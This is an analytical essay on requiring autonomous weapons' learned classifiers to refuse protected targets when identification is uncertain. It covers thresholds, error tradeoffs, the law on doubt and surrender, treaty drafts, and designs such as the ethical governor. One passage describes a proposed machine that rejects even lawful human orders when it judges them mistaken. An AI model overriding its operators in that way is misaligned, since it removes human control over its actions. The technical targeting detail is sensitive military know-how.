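# Requiring learned classifiers to refuse protected targets when identification is uncertain

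## What refusal means for a classifier, and how it goes wrong

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, the wounded, people who are surrendering, medical units and several other classes of people and objects. Some weapons now classify what their sensors detect and strike based on the result, without a human checking it first. For such a weapon, refusal means withholding or aborting an attack because the target is, or may be, protected.

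A drone filming at dusk might pick up a large tent at the edge of a village, with two vehicles beside it and a mark on the roof that could be a painted cross or a fold in the canvas. The tent may be a field hospital, a shelter for displaced families, or an enemy command post, which would be a lawful target. The software has only a few seconds of grainy footage from which to identify it.

### From an image to an action

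A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. A learned classifier gets its rule for doing this from examples. Engineers feed it images that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels most of the time. When the drone's image arrives, the program takes in a grid of brightness values, runs it through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw number $z_k$ for each category $k$. A common last step turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

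$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier's raw outputs for a tent are 1.2 for "medical tent", 0.3 for "civilian shelter" and 1.0 for "command post". Softmax converts these to scores of 0.45, 0.18 and 0.37. Medical tents and civilian shelters are both protected, so the protected score is the sum of the first two, 0.63.

A score of 0.63 for "protected" means a 63 per cent chance only if about 63 per cent of all cases scoring near 0.63 turn out to be protected. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so somebody has to check. The scores also add up to 1 whatever the camera is pointing at. Even a haystack under a tarpaulin will get three scores, because the list of classes doesn't include "none of these".

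A threshold turns the score into an action. The system refuses if the protected score is at or above some value $t$, and proceeds otherwise. For the same image and classifier, it holds fire on the tent if $t = 0.5$ but proceeds if $t = 0.7$. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, lists setting the confidence required for a match among the tasks that humans perform before launch. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much doubt is enough to refuse before anyone has seen the tent.

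### Two errors, one threshold

The system can go wrong in two ways. A missed protection is the error of treating a protected person or object as attackable. A false refusal is the error of refusing when the target was lawful. Suppose a test includes 100 protected tents and 100 command posts, with these (invented) results:

| The system refuses at a protected score of | Missed protections, out of 100 protected tents | False refusals, out of 100 command posts |
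|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 71 |

Lowering the threshold can only move tents from "proceed" to "refuse", and the tents that move are a mixture of hospitals, shelters and command posts, so reducing missed protections increases false refusals. In this example, the tradeoff also worsens as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 spares sixteen more protected tents and adds nine false refusals, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 spares four more and adds thirty-eight. Two protected tents score below 0.1, which means the classifier has mistaken them for command posts with high confidence. Only a threshold low enough to refuse nearly every tent would spare them.

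The right threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Someone has to make a moral and legal judgement about how much worse it is to strike a hospital than to spare a command post before statistical theory can be used to calculate a threshold. Reducing both errors together requires a wider separation between the two groups' scores, which can come from a better sensor, better training images, or a second look from closer in.

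False refusals matter even to someone who cares only about protection, because they push users to make the weapon refuse less often. Sari considers programming a weapon to disengage whenever an attack would raise legal questions it cannot resolve. He finds that this is the least technically demanding of the options he reviews, but that it comes at "a real cost in operational utility". Users of a weapon that refuses 71 lawful targets in 100 have a strong reason to turn the threshold back up.

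The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a system is looking for. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use the term when a system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, because the system they describe looks for threats. In a system that looks for protected people or objects, the same mistake is a false negative. A low false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of system it describes.

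### Where misidentification comes from

Misidentification means assigning a person or object to the wrong category, whether a human or a machine does it. It has at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a protected object and a lawful target produce the same sensor reading, and no calculation on that reading can tell them apart. Richard Moyes's *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, describes an anti-personnel mine that detonates under any weight above 10 kilograms. Its makers meant it for enemy soldiers, but it measures only pressure, so other people, animals and vehicles can also set it off. The paper's other example is a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine, so it cannot distinguish an army's vehicles from a village's. The drone's camera can have the same problem at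 dusk, when a red cross and a patch of dirt may appear as the same grey.

A classifier can also fail when the sensor picks up the difference but the conditions of use are unlike those in which engineers trained or tested it. Engineers call this distribution shift. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of armies that change their uniforms, and point out that a battlefield drifts further from the training images the longer a war goes on. Their white paper catalogues risks and contains no measurements, but it describes a common testing practice that makes the problem easy to miss. Developers split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then come from the same places, seasons and cameras, so a high test score is little evidence of how the classifier will perform on tents in another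 country in winter. Moyes also warns that objects which wrongly trigger a learned classifier may look nothing like the target to a person.

More pixels and more training images do not help when the label depends on facts that no image contains. A command post can occupy a tent identical to the surgical tent next door, and a tent that held patients in the morning can hold a headquarters by night. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (October 2025, reissued 2026), distinguishes military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars, from most other objects, which are civilian and become military objectives only through their use or intended use. The ICRC considers the cues for such use too dependent on context for a general sensor pattern. People are harder still to classify, since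 a fighter who is wounded or surrenders gains protection at that moment. Sari makes the related point that learned target recognition works with proxy features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. For a tent, the proxies are features such as canvas, antennas and parked vehicles, but its status depends on what happens inside.

Finally, someone may deceive the system. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Deception can make a lawful target look protected, or draw fire onto something protected. An error rate measured on ordinary images does not measure how often the classifier fails under deception, because a deceiver looks for the cases in which it fails.

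The causes also differ in whether the uncertainty shows up in the score. If the training images included plenty of dim tents of every kind, a dim tent will tend to get a middling score, and a cautious threshold will trigger a refusal. Where use decides the label, the score tends towards the proportion in the training images: if nine in ten tents of this pattern were command posts, the hospital will score about 0.1, like the others. An unfamiliar or deceptive image may produce any score, including a very confident one. A rule that refuses when confidence is low therefore protects much better against bad light than against a new kind of tent.

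### Weapons that select targets, and tools that advise

Who or what acts on the score matters as much as the score. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both define an autonomous weapon system roughly as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions (which circle an area until a target appears) and the guns that defend ships against missiles. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such a wide definition groups very different machines together. They would keep it only as a base for narrower definitions, and would add the words "if properly functioning" so that a weapon that breaks down still counts as autonomous and remains subject to any rules for such weapons.

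Diplomats have moved towards the same core definition. According to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It still covers a system when people choose the category of target and the system picks the individual objects. A drone that is sent to find command posts and selects our tent would count. The definition is not yet binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in November did not open negotiations on legal rules.

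Every autonomous weapon needs a target profile, the general sensor pattern that triggers it. For the mine, the profile is "more than 10 kilograms", which anyone can understand. For a learned classifier, the profile consists of the trained parameters and the threshold, and Moyes doubts that a commander could always work out what besides the intended targets would fit it. He thinks commanders need to know this because a profile only approximates what its designers intended, covering some things they didn't mean to attack and leaving out some they did.

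A decision-support tool uses software similar to an autonomous weapon's but applies no force. It sorts intelligence, flags objects or recommends targets, and a person decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a hospital for a command post, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support tool makes the same mistake, the hospital appears on a list, and harm follows only if somebody believes the list and acts on it. Refusal therefore also means something different for each. A weapon that refuses does not fire, while a tool that refuses leaves an object off the list or attaches a warning, and the person can still order the strike.

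Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages without the operator. So a requirement to refuse has to depend on how people are using a system at the time, not on what the system is called.

### Proceed unless, or refuse unless

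A designer must also decide what the system does when the classifier recognises nothing. A blocklist rule lets the system proceed unless it recognises something protected, while an allowlist rule makes it refuse unless it recognises a specified lawful target.

The dusk tent has a protected score of 0.63 and a "command post" score of 0.37. A blocklist rule that refuses at a protected score of 0.7 would let the attack proceed, while an allowlist rule that requires 0.7 for "command post" would refuse. The rules differ only in strictness here, because the scores add up to 1. Requiring at least 0.7 for the one lawful category amounts to refusing whenever the protected score exceeds 0.3, and a designer could get the same behaviour from a blocklist with a lower threshold. The difference is more than strictness when the classifier can also answer "none of these". Suppose an aid agency puts up an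 inflatable clinic of a type missing from the training images, and the classifier gives that answer. The blocklist rule lets the attack proceed because the classifier has not recognised anything protected, whereas the allowlist rule stops it because the classifier has not recognised a lawful target.

A blocklist fails by accepting as a target any protected person or object it does not recognise. Nobody can write a complete list of what hospitals, shelters and civilians look like, and the list will tend to omit makeshift and unusual cases. Moyes also objects on principle, because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A system that spares only what it recognises instead shifts the burden onto civilians to make themselves recognisable.

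An allowlist starts from the legally preferred presumption but fails differently, by accepting as targets protected things that resemble lawful ones. In Sari's example, a sensor contact might be a mobile rocket launcher or an ice-cream van, and knowing that launchers are lawful targets doesn't help determine which it is. Tightening the profile helps, but a very narrow profile will also miss many real launchers.

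How often resemblance leads to a wrongful strike depends heavily on the surroundings. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that Sari describes, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and aborts if the radar stops emitting. Few civilian objects emit similar signals. A profile based on engine heat is much more likely to match civilian objects. If three army lorries share a road with twenty-seven civilian vans and the sensor cannot tell them apart, a single strike has a one in ten chance of hitting a lorry. The base rate, which is the share of candidates the system encounters that are protected, is nine in ten on that road, and it can change within an hour without any change to the weapon's software.

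Designers can also combine the rules. Moyes writes the combination as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z", where x might be the heat-shape of a vehicle and y a medical emblem. The exception can only add refusals, so in principle the combined rule protects at least as well as the profile alone. If x is as loose as "a vehicle with a warm engine", nearly all the protection depends on recognising y. Even with a tighter x, a protected object is still exposed if it resembles the lawful target and carries no sign the classifier can detect, as with a field hospital working in plain army tents after dark.

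## What the law requires when a target's status is in doubt

A field hospital in unmarked army tents has the same legal protection as one with a red cross on the roof, because the protection comes from its medical work and the cross only makes that work visible. An attacker who cannot tell what the tents are therefore needs a rule for what to do when in doubt, and so does anyone writing a specification for a classifier.

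The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers wars between states. Most states have joined it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so the argument over US obligations is mostly about customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than by treaty.

### The rules and their trigger words

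Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects, but only for those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, houses and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using a school must presume that it is not. The tent at dusk is a harder case. The presumption applies to it because a family's shelter is a dwelling, but an attacker could argue that army-pattern tents are not normally civilian. The presumption for objects is weakest where a protected object looks military, which is also where an allowlist rule fails.

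Article 57 requires attackers, before they rely on a presumption, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and the ICRC stresses that humanitarian considerations count as well as military ones. The ICRC also holds that information must be up to date, and that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues while it is under way. A threshold fixed before launch is such an instruction, so it is not enough either.

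The duty to cancel an attack is the closest the treaty comes to a duty of refusal. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. But a fact has to become apparent to somebody. A pilot can see children run out of a building, but if a classifier's protected score climbs from 0.2 to 0.6 as a drone gets closer, nobody will know unless the system alerts them, and the attack won't stop automatically unless an engineer has connected the score to an abort. The ICRC places the duty on people, and concludes that a weapon must let its user monitor events and deactivate it in time. Where a design doesn't allow this, the ICRC would require the weapon to have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

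Article 41 protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This means anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article contains no presumption for doubtful cases, but it covers anyone whom the attacker recognises as out of the fight or who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. Wood points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, that the second phrase makes the attacker's belief irrelevant. A classifier's low score for "surrendering" therefore does not excuse a strike if the image plainly shows raised hands.

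None of these articles gives a numerical threshold, which a classifier needs before it can act. The terms "doubt", "feasible", "apparent" and "should be recognized" all require a judgement about a particular situation.

### How protection is lost, and the warning due to a hospital

Protection can also end, often because of facts a sensor cannot detect. Civilians lose theirs for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft is direct participation if the thief means to help the enemy, and the thief is then a lawful target while it lasts. If the thief means to sell the weapons, the theft is an ordinary crime and the thief remains protected, even though it would look the same on camera.

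Whether most objects are protected depends on how they are being used. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon launched during that time may reach it when it is carrying passengers again.

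Medical units have a stronger form of protection. Under the Geneva Conventions and Article 13 of the Protocol, a hospital loses it only if someone uses the hospital, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded. A time limit may not be required if, for example, troops are under fire from the building.

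The treaties also list things that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries may guard the door. Staff may also have rifles that they took from the wounded and have not yet handed over, and the patients may be soldiers. A camera could therefore record armed men at the entrance, a stack of rifles and a crowd in uniform at a hospital that fully complies with the law, and a classifier trained on pictures of command posts would detect many of the features it had learned to associate with them.

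The warning requirement also limits what a machine can decide. Article 57 generally requires attackers to warn civilians of an attack unless circumstances do not permit it, but a hospital cannot lose its protection without a warning. Somebody has to issue that warning, wait, and judge whether the staff have complied, and a classifier's output cannot replace those steps. A specification that follows the rule would make the weapon refuse to attack any medical unit it recognises, whatever else is in the image, and would require people to decide before launch whether a unit has lost its protection.

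### How much doubt is enough

Article 50(1) does not qualify the word "doubt", so the most literal reading is that any doubt triggers the presumption. In practice, though, hardly any identification in war is free of doubt, so a weapon built to follow this reading would refuse almost every target. Even the ICRC does not go as far as the literal reading. It would have attackers assess whether there are sufficient indicators in the particular situation to warrant an attack, and it regards this assessment as especially demanding for objects that normally serve civilians.

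When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it attached a statement that the presumption for persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available. The statement adds that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. The British reading therefore requires more doubt before the presumption applies, and it lets danger to the attacker's own side count against the presumption. That danger carries less weight when the weapon is uncrewed, because a drone that circles once more for a better look puts no pilot at risk, although soldiers elsewhere may be waiting for the strike.

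In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a test of reasonable belief when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that an attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. This was a criminal trial, so the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. The test therefore marks the point at which a mistake becomes a crime. A state that has years to write a weapon's requirements can set a much stricter standard.

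The American position has changed the most. For years the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Since a July 2023 revision, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. For classifiers, the old text was compatible with a blocklist rule, while the new text supports an allowlist rule because an absence of information now leads to refusal. The manual does not specify how strongly the information must indicate a military objective, so two commanders could apply it faithfully to the same tent and disagree.

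### Certainty as a number

If the law required a definite degree of certainty that a target is lawful, say 0.9, and the classifier's scores were reliable probabilities, the weapon would have to refuse any target with a protected score above 0.1. For a machine, the lawyers' dispute over doubt is about where to set this threshold.

Some scholars have proposed ways to decide how certain an attacker should be. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues on moral grounds that killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent a death, so an attacker needs a correspondingly strong basis for believing that the target is a combatant. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss propose a standard based on what a reasonable attacker would want to know in the same circumstances, which varies with the military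 value of the target and the harm a mistake would do.

A sliding scale that tolerates more doubt for more valuable targets matches how commanders reason, but it is awkward to build into a classifier. The military value of a target depends on what the target is, which is the fact in doubt. If the software mistakes a hospital for an army headquarters, the hospital appears to be a very valuable target, and the scale would then tolerate the most doubt. Unlike a program that multiplies a score by a value, a person may notice this circularity and check the identification again.

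The ICRC rejects the whole approach. It regards the status of a person as a contextual and qualitative assessment, which nobody can reduce to formulae or numerical values for a target profile. There is also an arithmetical problem with any figure that applies to one strike at a time. Take a weapon that makes twenty strikes, each with a 95 per cent chance of being on a lawful target, and assume that its errors are independent. The chance that at least one strike is wrong is

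$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A reasonable commander might accept 95 per cent certainty when deciding whether to attack a single tent, but might well refuse to launch a weapon that will more likely than not hit something protected before it runs out of munitions.

A classifier still needs a numerical threshold, and if the lawyers won't supply one, an engineer will, perhaps by leaving a default value unchanged. The ICRC can avoid choosing a threshold only because it would keep autonomous weapons out of the situations where that choice matters most.

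### Every strike the weapon could make

The ICRC's argument starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The law still requires a person to assess each attack, and the last chance to do so is at activation. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Before then, users must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee.

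The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, a check by the weapon's software at that moment looks more like part of the required verification. Against that view, the ICRC cites a treaty on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

Assessing every possible strike is manageable only if there are few of them. The ICRC therefore wants a new treaty to restrict autonomous weapons. They could engage only military objectives by nature, such as warships, whose status rarely changes between activation and strike. The treaty would limit how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of engagements, and would confine it to places without civilians. A person would supervise it wherever feasible. The ICRC argues that this is close to what armed forces already do,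 since most present systems engage missiles, radars or warships where there are no civilians, though it sees armed forces relaxing these limits.

Weapons that target people would be banned outright. Such weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from fighters and recognising surrender, which has no single agreed signal. Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States are among the states that read a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium, Cameroon and France read it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle may also produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity could leave no survivors and might then violate the separate rule against denying quarter.

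The ICRC holds that a technical safeguard does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a different weapon would allow a person to step in before the strike, the law may require the attacker to use that one, however good the autonomous weapon's safeguards are. The ICRC also holds that when the choice is between autonomous weapons, the same duty may favour the one that its user can stop quickly. By the same reasoning, the duty would favour a weapon that reliably refuses protected targets over one that does not.

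The ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot understand, predict and explain, and it names systems that incorporate machine learning as likely examples. It is most concerned about software that keeps changing after activation, but it also objects to opaque systems in general and likens their use to firing blind. This objection also applies to the refusal function, because if nobody can explain why a learned classifier holds fire on hospitals, it may also fail to hold fire for reasons nobody can explain.

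### The case that existing law is enough

Wood argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that is not in the law. The principle of distinction, which requires attackers to target only what is lawful, regulates what people do with weapons. It rules out particular uses but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems. In a war between regular armies, much of the task is recognising types of object, such as tanks or jet fighters, which machines can do. A weapon for use against soldiers would have to recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a human in the same position.

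Wood's argument about surrender relies on the word "clearly" in Article 41. The person surrendering has to make the intention plain, and the attacker has no duty to guess at hidden intentions. The recognised gestures, such as laying down arms and raising hands, also tend to remove the ability to fight. Wood maintains that machines can reliably recognise such gestures and that some existing platforms already do. This answers the objection that recognising surrender requires reading minds. It helps less when a soldier surrenders in an unusual way or uses a gesture that means different things to different armies.

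Wood argues that the law judges an attack on the wounded by the information available to the attacker. A soldier clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, but a helicopter crew often cannot, and the law does not require the crew to know what it could not have known. The principle goes back to a war crimes trial after the Second World War, in which the judges assessed a German general, Lothar Rendulic, on the information reasonably available at the time. A means of attack is therefore not unlawful merely because it makes an enemy's condition hard to determine.

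This standard produces an odd result for a weapon still being designed, because a coarser camera would reduce what the weapon "should" recognise and so lower the legal demand on it. The ICRC's position on precautions partly addresses this problem, because it requires attackers to consider what would have been feasible with another weapon. Wood agrees, and holds that whether an attack is lawful depends partly on whether a less harmful weapon was available. But the duty to choose weapons carefully exists to spare civilians, so it does little for wounded soldiers.

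The two sides disagree directly about civilian objects that match a target profile. Wood imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which it may strike by mistake. In Wood's view, the attack could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the military advantage outweighs the risk to civilians. The ICRC calls an attack indiscriminate if the weapon is set to engage troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood treats the expected mistakes as civilian harm to be weighed, like blast damage to a house next to the target, while the ICRC concludes from them that the user has not directed the weapon at military objectives.

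The ICRC's position is more convincing when the user knows that civilian vehicles in the area, such as excavators, fit the target profile, because the weapon will strike whatever matches. Wood's comparison is more convincing for rare mistakes, which happen with every weapon. Neither gives an error rate that separates the two cases. On Wood's view, a commander may accept more failures by a refusal function to recognise protected targets when the military stakes are high, whereas on the ICRC's view, foreseeable failures rule out the launch.

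Russia and the United States also resist new binding law. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia argued at the November 2026 talks that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, and cited an earlier paper in which it called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Both positions are consistent with applying the presumptions and the duty to cancel to autonomous weapons. The dispute is over whether those duties need to be translated into rules for machines. Most of the participating governments thought they do, because the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting in mind.

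### What the draft rules contain

A group of government experts has been meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its task from 2023 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A clause in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of 18 December 2025, provides that states "should" ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in a timely manner, "and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

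The deactivation clause does not create a duty to refuse. A timer that shut the weapon down after an hour would satisfy it, even if the weapon struck every tent it encountered before then. Refusal differs from deactivation because it spares one target without ending the mission. The December draft forbids making civilians or civilian objects the object of attack, and its general requirement to comply with humanitarian law incorporates the duties on doubt and surrender by reference. But it does not explicitly mention doubt, surrender, the wounded or medical units, and no clause requires a weapon to recognise protected status or to abort when it does.

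Some of the draft's other provisions would support a refusal function indirectly. It says that weapons should not be able to change their mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning. This would stop a system from loosening its own threshold in the field. The draft also says that states should test weapons in realistic simulations and take steps against bias in data sets. The measures it lists against unintended engagements are understandable interfaces, guidance and training, all of which concern people.

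The ICRC welcomed a requirement in a later draft, from July 2026, that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. This comes close to a requirement for the classifier itself. But the drafters had removed the December version's limit on targets to "military objects", which the ICRC understood to mean military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for this limit to be restored, and for a ban on any system that is triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people.

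The final session, in September, shows why it was hard to include firm duties in the group's report. In a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons was removed because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Løvold calls the report that the group then adopted heavily watered down. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is less critical, saying that the report leaves out some of the progress made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

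More than 70 states backed the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

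The convention's review conference took up the proposal from 16 November and finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to Løvold's account, at about two o'clock that morning the text on the screen still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

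The expert group has a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument by consensus. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, while the ICRC regretted that it did not clearly provide for negotiating binding rules. Jurist reports that states will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group finishes drafting it.

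## Proposals for building refusal into weapons

The draft treaty texts do not specify what a weapon should check before it fires, but several published designs do. Most of these designs exist only on paper or in simulation, so they are weak evidence of how many people a weapon would spare. They are better evidence of which parts of the law a programmer can write into code and which parts the programmer must assume have already been determined by a classifier.

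### The ethical governor

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described in 2009 with funding from the US Army. It is a separate program that sits between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that carries the attack out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), which surveys such systems, describes its core as a veto. The governor works in five steps:

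1. The control software proposes an attack and sends the proposal to the governor.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into plain statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a medical facility". A target counts as identified only if the certainty of the identification reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply on every mission, and changing them takes the permission of two people. Others come from the orders for that mission. A single match blocks the attack.
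4. If nothing matches, the governor looks for an obligation, meaning a mission rule that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, it blocks the attack.
5. If an obligation exists, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and buildings and looks for a way to attack that keeps the harm within a set limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

After a veto, the governor reports to the planning software which constraint caused it. Step 3 is a blocklist rule. The threshold in step 2 and the obligation in step 4 together form an allowlist rule, so the design refuses by default.

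Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation with a drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected every option that would have damaged either building, then approved one that might kill the people in the taxi.

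These scenarios show that the veto works when the statements are true. The simulation supplied the locations of the cemetery and the hospital, so the system did not have to recognise them, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this its main objection, asking how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly before the rules apply. If a field hospital is missing from the map and the camera fails to recognise it, step 2 produces no statement about a hospital, so step 3 finds nothing to prohibit.

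Later work mostly improved the reasoning. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line of successors, including "consequence engines", which simulate each possible action's outcome before choosing one, and governors that combine learned risk estimates with written rules. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) builds on Arkin's idea with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a given property. Such a proof can establish that a weapon never chooses an action it has classed as forbidden. But if the classifier gives a hospital tent a protected score of 0.1, the verified program will attack the tent without invalidating the proof.

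The ethical governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* objects that the comparison hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because a runaway engine destroys itself. An army loses something every time an ethical governor stops it from destroying a target it wants destroyed, and the army also sets the governor's thresholds. It is also unclear whether any army wanted the device. Asked whether the Department of Defense would use it, Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback".

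### Writing the rest of the law as formulas

The governor's fifth step is meant to apply proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Arkin's team used a table with five levels of target importance and four levels of damage, filled with hypothetical values. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference that a proportionality judgement needs.

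Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, nevertheless write the main legal tests as formulas. In their scheme an attack is proportionate if

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

where $IH$ is the expected incidental harm to civilians, $MA$ is the military advantage and $p$ is the highest acceptable ratio of one to the other. The system would repeat its tests until the moment when nobody can call the attack back, which fits the legal duty to cancel. It could also refuse to operate at all if the weapon was inherently indiscriminate. Kwik and colleagues want only to show that a programmer could write such a system, and they make no claim that anyone could build its parts. The formula needs a number for the value of a bridge and a number for $p$, and the law supplies neither.

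Another of their formulas contains a mistake that is easy to make. When two targets offer a similar advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians less. The formula selects the first target if the advantages are similar and attacking the first would harm civilians less, and otherwise selects the second. As written, it selects the second target whenever the advantages differ, however many civilians are nearby. A human reader can tell what was intended from the surrounding text, but a computer would run only the formula.

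Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, propose a still more ambitious form of refusal. A future machine would check each human order in several stages and look for signs that it was motivated by revenge or self-preservation. If it found such human error, it would reject even a lawful order. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake, and they acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max. That system pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated a stall. A machine that overrules human orders would also have to detect errors reliably, even though a commander's motives are harder to measure than the angle of a wing.

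### MinAI, a short list of prohibitions

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue that designers should attempt much less than full legal reasoning of Arkin's kind, which they call "MaxAI". They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, instead. A person chooses the target through the normal military process and sends it to the weapon, which never selects its own. The weapon then examines the target area on its way in. If it detects an unexpected protected symbol, protected site or sign of surrender, it does not carry out the order and switches to a failsafe action.

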